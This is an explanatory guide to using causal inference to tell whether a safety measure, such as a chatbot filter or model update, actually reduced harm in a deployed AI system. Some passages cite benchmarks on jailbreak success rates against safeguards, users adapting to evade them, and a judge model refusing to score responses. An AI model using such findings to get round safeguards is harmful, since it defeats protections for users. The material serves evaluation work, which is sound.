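# How to tell whether a safety measure changed outcomes in a deployed AI system

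## What it means to say that a measure changed an outcome

Companies that run AI systems and governments that regulate them try to make harmful events rarer by adding a filter to a chatbot, retraining a model, changing a usage rule or passing a law. The number of harmful events then changes, but it would have changed somewhat anyway, because it also depends on traffic, news, users' habits and chance. Whether the measure caused the change is a question of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. Its methods have long been used in medicine and economics, and Wilder and Zhou (2025) argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* that most of them carry over directly to deployed machine-learning systems.

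A hypothetical chat service handles 2 million conversations a week, and its reviewers confirm an average of 100 harmful responses a week. The weekly count has a standard deviation of 20, so if the counts follow a bell curve, a count of 140 or more occurs by chance about once a year. One week the count is 140. The operator then adds a filter that blocks some responses before users see them, and the next week the count is 100. The operator wants to announce that the filter prevented 40 harmful responses, a 29% reduction.

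### The outcome with the measure and without it

The measure is the deliberate change whose effect is in question, here the filter. The outcome is the quantity the operator wants to change, stated as a count with a denominator and a period. Here it is the number of confirmed harmful responses per 2 million conversations per week. The baseline is the record of the outcome before the measure or without it, here the earlier weeks, which averaged 100.

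The other two terms come from the potential outcomes framework, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomised experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended to data from outside experiments (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*). Y(1) is the number of harmful responses in the week after the filter went live, and Y(0) is the number there would have been in that same week without it. The effect of the filter is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Since the operator did switch the filter on, Y(1) is known to be 100. Y(0) is the counterfactual, and nobody knows it. If Y(0) was 140, the filter prevented 40 harmful responses. If it was 100, the filter prevented none. If it was 85, the filter added 15, perhaps because blocked users rephrased their requests until something worse got through. The operator's claim implicitly assumes that Y(0) equals the previous week's count of 140.

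*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) uses the term "fundamental problem of causal inference" for the fact that no one can observe both potential outcomes of the same unit. Someone who flicks a light switch in a dark room believes that the switch lit the room. Holland points out that this belief assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The assumption would be doubtful if the lights had been going on and off all evening for no apparent reason. Similarly, a weekly count with a standard deviation of 20 varies from week to week on its own, so we can't assume it would have stayed the same without the safety measure.

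Holland describes two ways around the problem. An investigator can assume stability and use an earlier measurement in place of the missing one, as laboratory scientists do with equipment they know well. Or the investigator can estimate an average effect over many units, instead of the effect on one, by exposing some to the measure and not others. A whole deployment in a given week is a single unit, and there is no second copy of the service with the same users, traffic and news running without the filter. But a deployment includes many conversations and users, so several of the methods for estimating an effect begin by dividing it into smaller pieces.

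Wang and colleagues list two conditions that must hold for Y(1) and Y(0) to be well defined. First, there must be only one version of the measure. If engineers loosen the filter's threshold on Wednesday, "the week with the filter" describes two different things. Second, the outcome for one unit must not depend on whether another unit got the measure. This condition fails if users blocked in one conversation open a second, unfiltered one. The framework can be used for any kind of measure. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies it to model training, with T = 1 if a given stage of training took place and T = 0 if it did not.

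An effect is always relative to an alternative, as Holland insists, and an operator without a filter would seldom do nothing. After a week of 140, it might have suspended accounts or added reviewers. The filter may have a much smaller effect compared with that response than compared with inaction. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) examine this problem for AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps by calling external tools. In a simulated customer-service setting, they randomly sent each eligible tool call either to review or straight to execution, with equal probability. Their framework distinguishes three effects of reviewing, say, an order cancellation: the effect of one review when later reviews remain random, the effect of one review when no others follow, and the gain from reviewing every cancellation compared with never reviewing anything. These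 effects differ because a review changes what the agent does next, including which calls it proposes, so adding up the effects of single reviews does not generally give the gain from reviewing every cancellation.

### Five parts of an observed change

A line of arithmetic separates what the operator saw from what the operator wants to know:

100 − 140 = [100 − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − 140]

The observed change of −40 equals the measure's effect plus the change that would have happened anyway. Similarly, Holland shows that if the measure has the same effect on every unit, the observed difference between the treated and untreated groups equals that effect plus the difference that would have existed without the measure.

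The change that would have happened anyway has several sources. *Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) lists nine rival explanations for a change that follows a social reform. Four of them matter most here: trend (which Campbell calls "maturation"), other events ("history"), changes in measurement ("instrumentation") and chance ("instability"). The operator observes only the sum of these four and the measure's effect. Here are two invented examples in which that sum is −40.

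| Part | At the chat service | If the filter helped | If it did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | The filter blocks harmful responses | −25 | 0 |
| Trend | The mix of users shifts slowly | +2 | −2 |
| Other events | A circulating trick for evading the model's rules goes out of fashion | −5 | −10 |
| Changed measurement | Reviewers fall behind and confirm fewer cases | 0 | −8 |
| Chance | The week of 140 was unlucky, or the next one lucky | −12 | −20 |
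| Observed change | | −40 | −40 |

A confounder is a trend or outside event that coincides with the measure and also changes the outcome. In Wang and colleagues' job-training example, motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work anyway, so participants would do better than non-participants even if the course taught them nothing. At the chat service, the likely confounders arose from the same events that prompted the filter. The bad week that alarmed the engineers, for example, may also have led a moderator to ban the accounts behind it. Confounders can also hide an effect. Wilder and Zhou describe a hypothetical deployment after which average outcomes improve, but by less than they would have if the organisation's earlier upward trend had continued. The system does harm, even though a simple before-and-after comparison would show progress.

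Campbell's main case closely resembles the filter. Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered a severe crackdown on speeding. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and the governor announced that the programme had saved 40 lives. Campbell considered the rival explanations. The weather might have been drier in 1956, or more drivers might have worn seat belts, and an investigator could check both against records. A long-running decline could not explain the fall, since deaths had been rising before the crackdown, and there was no sign that the state had changed the way it recorded deaths. Chance was a more serious possibility. The fall of 1956 was the largest in the series, but it barely exceeded three other falls between 1951 and 1958, and it was smaller than two of the earlier rises. Campbell credited the crackdown with some effect, mostly because deaths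 kept falling through 1959, and faster than in comparable states, but he never endorsed the figure of 40.

The measurement part can be much larger than all the others. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, reported petty larcenies rose sharply because his reform led officers to record complaints that had previously gone missing. Reported homicides hardly changed. An AI company that launches a filter along with a better detector of harmful responses should expect something similar.

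It is easy to keep inventing alternative explanations for a finding, so Campbell held that an alternative counts against the finding only if it is plausible in the setting, not merely possible. Someone should then investigate the plausible ones.

### What chance alone could do

Chance is the only one of the four rival explanations with a standard calculation. Suppose the baseline consists of 52 independent weeks and only the filter changed. The natural estimate of Y(0) is then the baseline average, 100, and the estimated effect is 100 − 100 = 0.

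The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance puts into an estimate. A single week's count varies by 20, and the average of 52 weeks varies by 20/√52, or about 2.8. The standard error of the difference between them is √(20² + 2.8²), or about 20.2. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from about −40 to +40. One week of data is therefore compatible with a filter that removes 40 harmful responses a week, has no effect, or adds 40.

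The "95%" describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If analysts used that procedure in a long run of studies whose assumptions all held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against reading the figure as a 95% chance that this particular interval contains the true effect. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain an interval is, but that people make fewer mistakes with estimates and intervals than with significance tests.

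Those tests use the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the one observed if every assumption behind the calculation were true, including the assumption of no effect. In the operator's comparison of 140 with 100, the difference between two independent weeks has a standard error of 20 × √2, or about 28. The gap of 40 is therefore 1.4 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.16. Two ordinary weeks would differ by 40 or more about one time in six. This does not mean there is a 16% probability that the filter did nothing, and a p-value above the customary cut-off of 0.05 does not establish that it did nothing.

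Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value bears on all the assumptions behind a comparison at once. The operator's comparison falsely assumes that the week with the count of 140 was an ordinary one. The operator acted because that count was high, and extreme weeks tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). Comparing the filter week with the baseline average instead gives a p-value of 1, the best possible fit with no effect. This doesn't show that the filter had no effect, because the same data also fit a filter that removes 20 harmful responses a week, with a p-value of about 0.32.

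A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. If the filter truly removes 20 responses a week, a fifth of the total, a study with one week of data has about 17% power at the 0.05 cut-off. Sixteen weeks of data would raise it to about 94%.

### What more data cannot repair

Collecting more weeks of data reduces the part of the error due to chance. With 52 filtered weeks and 52 baseline weeks, the standard error falls from 20.2 to 3.9. The other three parts don't shrink, and Campbell noted that significance tests are irrelevant to them.

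Suppose that the filter does nothing, but that in the week of its launch the reviewers received new guidelines under which they miss 8 harmful responses a week. The estimate is still off by 8 after a year, but the interval around it narrows and would typically run from about −16 to just below zero. The operator would then report a statistically significant fall in harmful responses that was due entirely to miscounting. An existing trend is worse because the error grows over time. If harmful responses were already declining by half a response a week, a comparison of averages is off by about 13 in the filter's first week and by 26 after a full year.

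Statisticians therefore ask about identification, whether a design would reveal the effect if the data were unlimited, separately from precision, whether the present data are plentiful enough. A larger sample helps with precision only. Identification depends on where the analyst gets the substitute for Y(0), and there are five usual sources:

- In a randomised comparison, a random draw decides which users or conversations get the filter, and the rest supply the counterfactual, on the assumption that filtering some does not alter the outcomes of the others.
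- In a replay, engineers run the same stored inputs through the system with and without the filter, on the assumption that users would have sent those inputs either way.
- In a before-and-after analysis, known in its careful form as an interrupted time series, the analyst projects the earlier level and trend forward, on the assumption that they would have continued and that nothing else changed when the filter arrived.
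- In a difference-in-differences analysis, the analyst subtracts the change in a group that never got the filter, on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.
- With a synthetic control, the comparison is a weighted average of several untreated units that tracked the treated one before the measure, on the assumption that it would have gone on tracking it.

With randomisation and replay, the same reviewers can count outcomes with and without the measure by the same rules, and without knowing which group a response came from. Any change in measurement then affects both counts equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. An operator who can only compare outcomes before and after deployment lacks this advantage. For such comparisons, Wilder and Zhou ask that the evaluation report at least the trend before deployment and any change in who was using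 the system.

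## Choosing what to count and checking the count

The operator of the hypothetical chat service counts "confirmed harmful responses", but that phrase is ambiguous. It is unclear, for example, whether a response counts if the filter blocked it before the user saw it, or whether ten harmful responses in one conversation count as ten events or one. Two engineers with the same logs could decide differently, and one could report a fall while the other reports a rise. It is better for the operator to decide before looking at the numbers, because afterward they will be tempted to choose the definition that makes the filter look better.

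### Writing the outcome down

Suppose the operator writes the following before the launch:

> We count conversations in which the user saw at least one response that two of three reviewers judged to break the content policy of 1 March. We report the count per 2 million conversations started, by date of conversation, for the 16 weeks before and the 16 weeks after launch. The filter succeeds if this rate falls by at least 20% and it blocks no more than 1 in 1,000 harmless requests.

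If no conversation contains more than one harmful response, the baseline is still 100 a week. The words "the user saw" matter because the filter acts after the model has produced its response, so a count of the model's raw output would not fall however well the filter worked. The date of the policy matters because some responses that are acceptable now would count as harmful under a stricter policy next month.

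Under this definition, the filter could lower the rate just by increasing the total number of conversations. If blocked users give up and start again, the total might rise from 2 million to 2.2 million a week, and the same 100 harmful conversations would then give a rate 9% lower. Counting per user would avoid this.

The last sentence of the definition has two conditions because a filter that blocked everything would meet the first. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests filters for AI agents that act in a physical environment, therefore includes safe instructions as well as unsafe ones. It also records how much each filter slows the agent down.

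### What to divide by

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, list three things that a raw count of incidents mixes together. They amount to a product:

reported incidents = harm per unit of use × amount of use × share of incidents reported

The count doubles if any one of the three factors doubles. Dividing by the amount of use removes only the effect of the second factor, and only if the numerator and the denominator cover the same activity.

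Driverless cars have an unusually good denominator because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report the miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the cars covered 23.4 million miles in autonomous mode. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on press reports, lists 39 incidents for the same period, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was roughly flat while the rate per mile drifted downwards, and Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving accounts for the incidents. But the decline in the rate had a p-value of 0.274, so chance could easily have produced it. They also acknowledge that the miles were driven in California while some of the incidents happened elsewhere. A company that expanded into another state could therefore add incidents without adding to the reported miles.

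For most AI systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to miles driven. In their study of deepfakes, the same researchers had to use the number of users who had starred eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. Stars measure interest in the tools, which could rise or fall without any change in how many deepfakes people make.

Even a company with complete logs has to choose which unit to count, such as users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users active in a given week but only 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference for the same signs. The paper's two figures for suicide can't be compared directly because they also differ in which signs they include. The figure for users (0.15%) covers explicit signs of planning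 or intent, while the figure for messages (0.05%) also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

Evaluators of AI agents often have to choose between counting single steps and counting whole tasks. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) examines a guard model, a classifier that labels an agent's steps safe or unsafe, on 731 steps from 72 harmful and 125 harmless interactions. The harmful interactions were 37% of the total but supplied 72% of the steps because they were much longer. The guard's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe steps it catches with the share of its alarms that are right, was 0.902 when every step had equal weight and 0.719 when every interaction did. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on unsafe and on safe cases, was similar under both weightings (0.754 and 0.776). A company that switched units and metrics between two reports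 could therefore report a large change in performance even if the guard had stayed the same.

### Test scores and harm in use

Testing a filter on a fixed set of dangerous requests is much easier than counting harm among users, and many claims about safety measures are really claims about test scores. When a filter misses a dangerous request, harm follows only if the model complies, the answer is useful, and the user acts on it.

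*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails* measures two of these steps separately. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the filter never intervenes, and the hazard success rate is the share in which the agent brings about the harmful result. The hazard success rate is typically lower because an agent that receives a dangerous instruction may fail to carry it out. A filter could therefore halve its bypass rate and prevent very little harm, if the additional requests it caught were ones the agent would have failed to carry out anyway.

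*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes the same distinction for chat models, and its results show how much a score depends on the attacker. One safeguard was a prompt that primes the model to refuse. Attacks succeeded 75% of the time against an adversary that searched for fluently worded prompts, 13% when the attack was a suffix added to the request, and 3% when the request was plain. The safeguard's failure rate in a deployed system therefore depends on the mix of attacks it faces. If 1% of harmful requests use fluent attacks and the rest are plain, about 4% of all harmful requests succeed. If a guide to writing fluent attacks circulates and their share rises to 10%, about 10% succeed, even though the safeguard and its test scores are unchanged.

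Users also adapt to safeguards. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research on protecting young people, found that none of the papers it covered had evaluated a safeguard after users had had time to adapt to it. This omission is serious in this field because the young people a safeguard protects are often the ones trying to get round it. The review also points out that a system can work as designed and still be unsafe if it was designed for a different setting.

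Test scores are still useful because they are quick to obtain and can cover dangers too rare to show up in a month of traffic. They can also reveal a filter that fails on obvious cases, which is unlikely to do better in deployment. A better score is a reason to expect less harm, but checking whether harm actually fell requires counting it separately in deployment.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

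No team can read 2 million conversations a week, so a classifier usually screens them first. Its sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of harmful conversations it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags. When harm is rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

Suppose that 100 of the 2 million conversations are truly harmful, or 1 in 20,000. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. It flags 80 of the harmful conversations and about 200 harmless ones, 280 in all. Two quite different changes then produce the same result:

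| Situation | Truly harmful | Harmful and flagged | False alarms | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 100 | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| True harm halves | 50 | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| False alarms fall by a fifth | 100 | 80 | 160 | 240 |

Flags can fall by 14% when the filter has prevented half of all harm, in which case the drop greatly understates the filter's effect. They can also fall by 14% when the filter has prevented nothing, perhaps because an engineer cleaned up the classifier.

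The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let p be the true share of harmful conversations, q the share the classifier flags, s its sensitivity and f its false-positive rate. The flags consist of real finds and false alarms:

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Before the filter, the flagged share, q, is 280 out of 2 million, or 0.00014. The estimate is (0.00014 − 0.0001) / (0.8 − 0.0001), which is 0.00005, or 100 harmful conversations. After it, with 240 flags and the same error rates, the formula gives 50, which is correct if true harm halved. But if the drop in flags came from false alarms falling by a fifth, the right answer is still 100, and the operator gets it only by using the new false-positive rate of 0.00008. The correction therefore needs the classifier's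 error rates from both periods. An operator who measured them only before the launch is assuming they stayed the same.

A false-positive rate this small is hard to measure, because reviewers would have to read about a million randomly sampled harmless conversations to find about 100 false alarms. Even then, the measured rate would have an error of around 10% from chance. That is 20 false alarms a week, which becomes an error of 25 harmful conversations in the formula's estimate. The estimate can even be negative in a week with unusually few flags.

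Checking all 280 flags takes less work. Reviewers would confirm 80, and dividing that by the 80% sensitivity gives 100 again, without using the false-positive rate. They still need to find the sensitivity, but the 20 missed conversations are among almost 2 million unflagged ones, about 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 would contain none of them nine times out of ten. Reviewers can get a better estimate by sampling heavily from conversations that the classifier scored just below its threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

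The safety measure itself can also change the classifier's sensitivity. Suppose the filter removes 50 of the 100 harmful responses, all of them blatant ones that the classifier would also have caught. The classifier then catches 30 of the remaining 50 and misses the same 20 as before, so its sensitivity drops from 80% to 60% even though the classifier hasn't changed. Confirmed cases fall by 63%, from 80 to 30, when the true reduction is 50%. In the extreme case, the operator uses one classifier both to filter and to count. The filter then removes every response the classifier would have counted, so the count falls to zero while the 20 it misses still reach users every week.

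### When the judge or the rules change

Many companies now also use language models to do the reviewers' job, and replacing one such judge with another can change the count more than a filter would. Gao (2026) compared automated judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 model responses. A classifier trained for the purpose caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. For three general chat models prompted to act as judges, 81–94% of flagged responses were harmful, but the models caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. The number of responses a judge flags equals the true number of harmful responses times the share it catches, divided by the share of its flags that are correct. For every 100 harmful responses in Gao's sample, the trained classifier would flag about 117 responses and the weakest chat model 6 or 7. A service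 that switched from the first to the second would record about 94% less harm even if the true amount had not changed.

The differences aren't always so extreme. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before they answer, three widely used safety classifiers flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses. The paper describes these rates as similar and finds that trends are generally consistent across classifiers when averaged over many responses. That is reassuring for an operator who uses the same classifier throughout, but one who replaced the strictest with the most lenient would record a 30% reduction even if the responses hadn't changed, which is more than the 20% the filter needs to succeed. The classifiers also disagreed about which responses were harmful. Cohen's kappa was between 0.47 and 0.66 for each pair, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1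 is perfect agreement.

Judges can differ this much because they apply different rules. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares several. One rule counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of 37 stock phrases of refusal, so a harmless but rambling answer counts as a success. Under another, a model scores harm from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as a success. Raising the cutoff to 4 could only lower the count. A detector of toxic language can miss dangerous instructions because they are often polite. It flagged 3 of 1,040 responses to one type of attack, and none of those 3 was among the 48 successful ones.

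The operator also needs a rule for cases the judge won't score. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the judge was a language model that refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses. The refusals weren't random, and counting them as "no harm" would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard. The paper therefore reports a range, counting every refusal as safe at the low end and as a breach at the high end. For the prompt that primes the model to refuse, the range was 68–77%.

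The simplest precaution is to keep the judge's version, instructions and cutoff fixed until the comparison is over. If a change is unavoidable, the operator can have the new judge score stored responses from both periods, shuffled to hide which period each came from. A fixed judge still makes mistakes, as the 14% fall in flags showed, but new mistakes are less likely to start in the same week as the measure.

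### Press reports and mandatory reports

An outsider who wants to know whether a law or a company's decision made AI safer usually can't see the logs and has to rely on incidents that somebody chose to report. California offers a rare chance to check such a record, because driverless car companies must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with the monthly incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

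The correlation was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The monthly press-based count would therefore account for less than 2% of the variation in reported collisions. Reporting delays don't explain the weak correlation, since shifting the press-based series by two months raised it only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant result. The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its stated dates cover only 74.

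Part of the gap also comes from differences in what the two records cover. The database includes incidents outside California and incidents with Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a human is supposed to supervise. The mandatory reports include minor bumps that no newspaper would mention. Even so, the comparison is evidence against using press-based counts as a stand-in for collisions, because months with many stories were hardly more likely than other months to have many crashes.

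Counts of incidents reported in the press can be a badly misleading stand-in for counts of collisions, as the Cruise case shows. In October 2023 one of the company's robotaxis struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its reported collisions fell from 6–8 a month to near zero. But the press-based series for all driverless cars averaged 0.37 standard deviations higher over the following six months than over the six months before. The rise was well within the range of chance, and Abraham and colleagues, who tested a number of laws and company decisions this way, attributed it to a burst of media coverage. An analyst with only the press-based series would have found no sign that the suspension had reduced collisions.

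The mandatory reports correctly show that Cruise's cars stopped colliding, but this happened because the cars stopped driving. The fall in collisions doesn't show whether the cars had become safer per mile, since they drove too few miles to calculate a reliable rate. It also doesn't show whether the streets became safer, which depends on how Cruise's passengers travelled instead.

The choice of date used to count incidents can reverse a result. In the database, reports on driverless cars lagged behind the events by an average of 170 days. Abraham and colleagues found a rising trend over the decade when they counted incidents by the date they happened, but a falling one when they counted by the date of the report. Late reports also make counts for the most recent months too low, and those are often the months just after a new measure. For deepfakes, the researchers corrected for this by multiplying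 the latest month's count by up to five.

Severity ratings can mislead in the same way. Abraham and colleagues weighted the driverless-car incidents by seriousness, using a rating already in the database. It placed none of the 75 incidents in the "severe" category, although the record includes fatal crashes. The rating reflected analysts' views of the impact on national security, so it was a poor guide to whether anyone was hurt.

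### The 65–80% figure for ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT's default model had reduced responses that "fall short of our desired behavior" by 65–80% in conversations about mental health. The announcement's three sets of figures come from different conversations, judges and comparison models.

| Area | Live use, compared with the GPT-5 of 15 August | Hard automated tests: share of acceptable responses, previous GPT-5 and new model | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
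|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% fewer undesired responses | 27% and 92% | 39% fewer (677 responses) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 77% and 91% | 52% fewer (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% fewer | 50% and 97% | 42% fewer (507 responses) |

The headline figure comes from the first column. OpenAI says the reductions for severe symptoms and emotional reliance are estimates from recent production traffic, meaning real conversations. For suicide and self-harm, it says only that it "observed" the reduction as it rolled out the improved model and additional safeguards. Elsewhere it mentions improvements in production traffic for all three areas, so the suicide and self-harm figure probably comes from there too, but it covers the model and the safeguards together.

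The automated tests use more than 1,000 conversations per area, chosen because they were likely to draw bad responses. In these tests, the share of undesired responses to severe symptoms fell from 73% to 8%. OpenAI warns that error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary traffic. The tests are useful for comparing two models on difficult cases, but an 8% error rate here does not mean that 92% of real users in distress get a good answer.

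The clinicians' ratings show smaller reductions, 39–52%, but they can't be used to check the 65–80% figure because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5, and they judged challenging cases. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and two people labelling responses by coin toss would agree half the time.

OpenAI says that when events are rare, small differences in measurement can have a significant impact on the reported numbers, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. False positives can have a large effect on a percentage like 65%. OpenAI estimates that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the rest, so that 44% of the flagged messages are genuine. Suppose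 also that the model responds badly to 10% of the genuine ones and to none of the false alarms, which are easier to answer well. The measured rate of bad responses is then 4.4%. If a revised detector raised twice as many false alarms, the rate would fall to 2.9%, a 36% reduction with no change in the model.

These error rates are invented, and OpenAI does not report that its detector changed between the two measurements. With the same numbers, false alarms would have to increase more than fourfold to produce a fall of 65%, so a change in the detector probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. It could still explain a good part, and OpenAI does not give the counts behind the production figures or their confidence intervals. It does caution that its tools will evolve and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones.

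A more basic limitation is that all three columns measure the quality of the model's responses, not whether users in distress sought help, felt better or came to less harm. The standard for the first two columns is a set of detailed guides that OpenAI calls taxonomies. OpenAI also used these guides to teach the model how to respond, so the model should do better by that standard, just as a filter does well when its own classifier is used for the count. The clinicians offer a partly independent view, although members of the same network of doctors also wrote ideal responses for OpenAI's research.

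## How large an effect the data could show

Even an accurate count rises and falls by chance, so a filter's effect is detectable only if it is large compared with those movements. Before launching the filter, the operator can use its old records to work out how large the effect would have to be. If the planned study can only detect a fall of 40% and the filter will plausibly achieve 10%, the operator should change or drop the study.

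### How much the count varies on its own

If harmful conversations happened independently of one another, each with the same small probability, the weekly counts would follow a Poisson distribution. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so counts averaging 100 a week would have a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of √100, or 10. The chat service's weekly counts have a standard deviation of 20 and therefore a variance of 400, four times the Poisson value. Statisticians call this overdispersion.

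If weekly counts average 100 and follow a Poisson distribution, their standard deviation is 10, and a count of 130 or more comes up roughly once in ten years. If the standard deviation is actually 20, a count that high comes up about every 15 weeks, so an operator who assumed Poisson counts without checking would treat ordinary weeks as alarming.

Dividing the variance of the past weekly counts by their average tests for overdispersion. With 52 weeks of true Poisson counts, this ratio would lie between about 0.65 and 1.4 in 95% of cases, so a ratio of 4 is clear evidence of overdispersion. With only 8 weeks, the range is 0.24 to 2.3, so a ratio of 2 could be due to chance.

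Overdispersion often comes from clustering, because the same user tends to cause several harmful conversations. Suppose that in a typical week 40 users have one harmful conversation each and 10 users have six each, for a total of 100. If the number of users in each group varies independently as a Poisson count, the variance of the total is 40 × 1² + 10 × 6² = 400. Clustering alone would then explain the whole standard deviation of 20. The operator can do the same calculation with the real logs.

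If clustering is the explanation, it may be better to count users instead of conversations. The number of users would vary from week to week by about √50, or 7, which is 14% of its average of 50, whereas the number of conversations varies by 20% of its average. If the number of users varies by much more than 7, something is affecting many users at once, such as a newly circulating trick for evading the model's rules. More traffic reduces the noise from clustering relative to the average, but not the noise from a trick that reaches everybody.

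### Weeks that resemble their neighbours

A trick that circulates for a month raises the figures for four or five neighbouring weeks. To measure this autocorrelation, the operator takes each week's deviation from the average, multiplies it by the next week's deviation, averages the products and divides by the variance. The result, ρ, lies between −1 and 1. If ρ is 0.5 and one week's figure is 20 above the average, the next week's tends to be 10 above it.

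The average of n independent weeks has a variance of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single week. Autocorrelation makes this variance larger because highs and lows come in runs and cancel less often. If the correlation shrinks by a factor of ρ with each further week of separation, then over a long series the variance of the average grows by a factor of

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

This factor is 1.5 when ρ is 0.2, 3 when ρ is 0.5 and 9 when ρ is 0.8. When ρ is 0.5, twelve weeks therefore give about as precise an average as four independent weeks would. Splitting the weeks into days doesn't help, because although it gives seven times as many data points, neighbouring days resemble each other even more than neighbouring weeks do.

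Estimates of ρ are imprecise. Their standard error is roughly 1/√n, or 0.14 for 52 weeks, so an estimate of 0.3 is compatible with values from about 0.03 to 0.57 and with inflation factors from 1.1 to 3.7. A steady trend also looks like autocorrelation, so the operator should subtract any trend before estimating ρ. As a rougher check that needs no formula, the operator can run the planned comparison on data from before the filter existed, subtracting each four-week average from the next. The spread of those differences shows how much noise to expect in the real comparison. A year of data contains only six separate pairs of four-week blocks, but if the two averages in a pair commonly differ by 20, the operator should not trust a formula that puts the typical difference at 7.

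### The smallest effect a study would detect

In *Minimum Detectable Effects*, Bloom (1995) proposed expressing a study's sensitivity in the units of the outcome. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that would give a statistically significant result with a stated probability, usually 80%. It is a multiple of the standard error.

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect in a bell curve. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of them would fall short of the cut-off. For 80% of them to pass it, the true effect must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The sum is

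minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

With four independent weeks on each side of the launch, the standard error of the difference is √(400/4 + 400/4), or 14.1. The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 14.1, or about 40 harmful conversations a week, which is 40% of the baseline. Other designs for the chat service give these results:

| Weeks before and after | Autocorrelation | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
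|---|---|---|---|
| 52 and 1 | 0 | 20.2 | 57 |
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 14.1 | 40 |
| 12 and 12 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 40 |
| 52 and 4 | 0 | 10.4 | 29 |
| 16 and 16 | 0 | 7.1 | 20 |
| 16 and 16 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 34 |

Twelve weeks on each side with an autocorrelation of 0.5 provide no more information than four independent weeks. The inflation factor is an approximation for long series. An exact calculation for two adjacent blocks of twelve weeks gives a smallest detectable effect of 36% instead of 40%. The operator's written plan, with 16 weeks on each side and a target of 20%, is just large enough if the weeks are independent. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, it would need about 48 weeks on each side.

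An estimate can be statistically significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect, though people often assume it can't. *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, from MDRC, a research organisation that evaluates social programmes, explains that an estimate needs to reach only 1.96 standard errors, or about 70% of the minimum detectable effect. With four weeks on each side, an observed fall of 28 would be significant. But if the true fall were 28, the study would have only about an even chance of producing a significant result.

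Bloom recommends a one-sided test, which looks only for the intended effect and lowers the multiple from 2.8 to 2.49. He reasons that an organisation keeps a programme that works and changes or drops one that doesn't, so it doesn't need to tell a useless programme from a harmful one. For the chat service, this would lower the minimum detectable effect from 40 to 35. The argument is weaker for a safety filter, because the operator needs to act faster if the filter increases harm than if it does nothing. The operator has to choose between one-sided and two-sided tests before seeing the data.

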